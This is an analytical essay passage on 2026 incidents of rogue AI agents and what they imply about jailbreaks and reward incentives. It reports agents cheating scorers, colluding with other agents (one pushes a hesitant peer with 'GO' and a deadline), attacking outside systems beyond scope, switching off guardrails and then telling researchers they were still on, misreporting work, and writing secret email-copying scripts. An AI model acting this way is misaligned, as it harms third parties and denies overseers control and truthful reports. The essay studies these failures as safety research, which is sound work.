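If an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting failure and nobody is checking, it gains by trying even a cheat that works one time in a hundred. A reward of 0.1 for an honest report would remove that incentive, but it would also teach the agent to give up on a task it had a 5% chance of solving properly.

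Reward for passing doesn't fully explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer. A few reasoned that they had already spoiled their own chances, which fits a concern for the score, but others wrote of helping their "peers" or obeying the "collective". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the models again applied trained behaviour too broadly. This case is closer to the jailbreak argument, because OpenAI had rewarded teamwork only where it wanted it.

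According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company didn't try to present any of it as somebody else's misuse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said at GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless.

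The institute stressed that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The institute also counted completed attacks, so part of the increase could reflect greater skill rather than willingness. OpenAI's claim and the institute's finding may both be true, since they come from different tests.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

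The model had also become less inclined to stop before a task was finished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. This is the dilemma in the calculation above, and it supports the idea that pressure to finish tasks causes much of the rule-breaking.

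An optimist can fairly say that the system worked, because in 2026 a test stopped a valuable product before its public release, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had no release test for GPT-4o's flattery. But OpenAI had just announced progress on this problem when the next version did worse, and the company had to investigate why. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Pope would have recommended much the same. The plan may have worked, since GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's small set of reward-hacking tests.

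### Disclosures since then

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. On 17 September, OpenAI disclosed six more, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A week later, Collins (2026, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*) reported that agents had switched off their safeguards and then told researchers they were still on.

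On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's internal investigation found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, and that the company ignored earlier warnings. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles it out for a problem the whole industry shares. Eighty cases is a lot, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran.

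Two days after the suit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent, whose working memory had been reset, had written the scripts a few weeks earlier and never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour "might be rooted in" training meant to make models resist prompt injection, though OpenAI said it was uncertain. If the guess is right, training against outside attackers helped cause misbehaviour when no attacker was present. Scott Alexander had given a similar warning that training could replace one fault with another.

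### Whether the 2023 evidence foretold this

Alexander noticed in 2022 that ChatGPT could explain its rules well and then break them. The agents of July 2026 did the same, as did GPT-6 Astra in the British tests. Anyone who concluded from the early jailbreaks that a model can know a rule and still break it was right.

But nothing in DAN or Sydney suggested why agents would attack a company for days. A jailbroken ChatGPT had no task of its own to pursue, and Sydney's threats led to nothing outside the chat. Two other earlier cases resemble the July incident more closely. OpenAI itself pointed to one, a game-playing program from about ten years earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same rewards. The other is the o1 exercise of 2024. A researcher who had never heard of Sydney could have predicted much of what happened in July 2026 from these two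 cases.

In 2023, some readers of the optimists' essays suggested that an agent might get around its own rules, fool whatever scored it, or talk other models into breaking theirs. All three happened in July. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated because "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and another replied with "GO" and a six-minute deadline. This was much like a jailbreak, except that the attacker was also an AI. But the readers had based their predictions on how agents earn rewards, and didn't need the 2023 jailbreaks to make them.

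### Telling the explanations apart

If jailbreaks and rogue agents share a cause, such as rules that the model learned only weakly in training, then models that resist jailbreaks should also stay within their tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial counterexample. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in July 2026, and copies of it helped attack Hugging Face that same month. However, FAR.AI tested the public product, while those copies ran with the hacking filters switched off. A fair comparison would measure both failures in the same model under the same conditions.

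To go further, OpenAI could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, and give only one of them tasks where cheating is rewarded and honest failure is not. If that copy broke more rules as an agent but was no easier to jailbreak, rewards for success would be the main cause of the rule-breaking. If it also became easier to jailbreak, the alarmed reading would be much stronger, because a fault in one part of training would have weakened the model's adherence to its rules in general. This is a real possibility, because in the persona experiments, rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers was enough to make it malicious in general.

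Rule-breaking that doesn't help an agent complete a task would also be informative. The email scripts may be an example, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they would have helped the agent finish anything. One unexplained case is weak evidence, but repeated cases would be hard to attribute to rewards for success.

On 3 December, OpenAI explained that fixed tests of this kind cover only known risks and that capable models can recognise a test and adjust to it (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The adjustment doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI found that the models most inclined to reason about how they were being scored heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

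Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four evaluators access to its unreleased models, training data and staff. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and could see whether rule-breaking grows as training continues.
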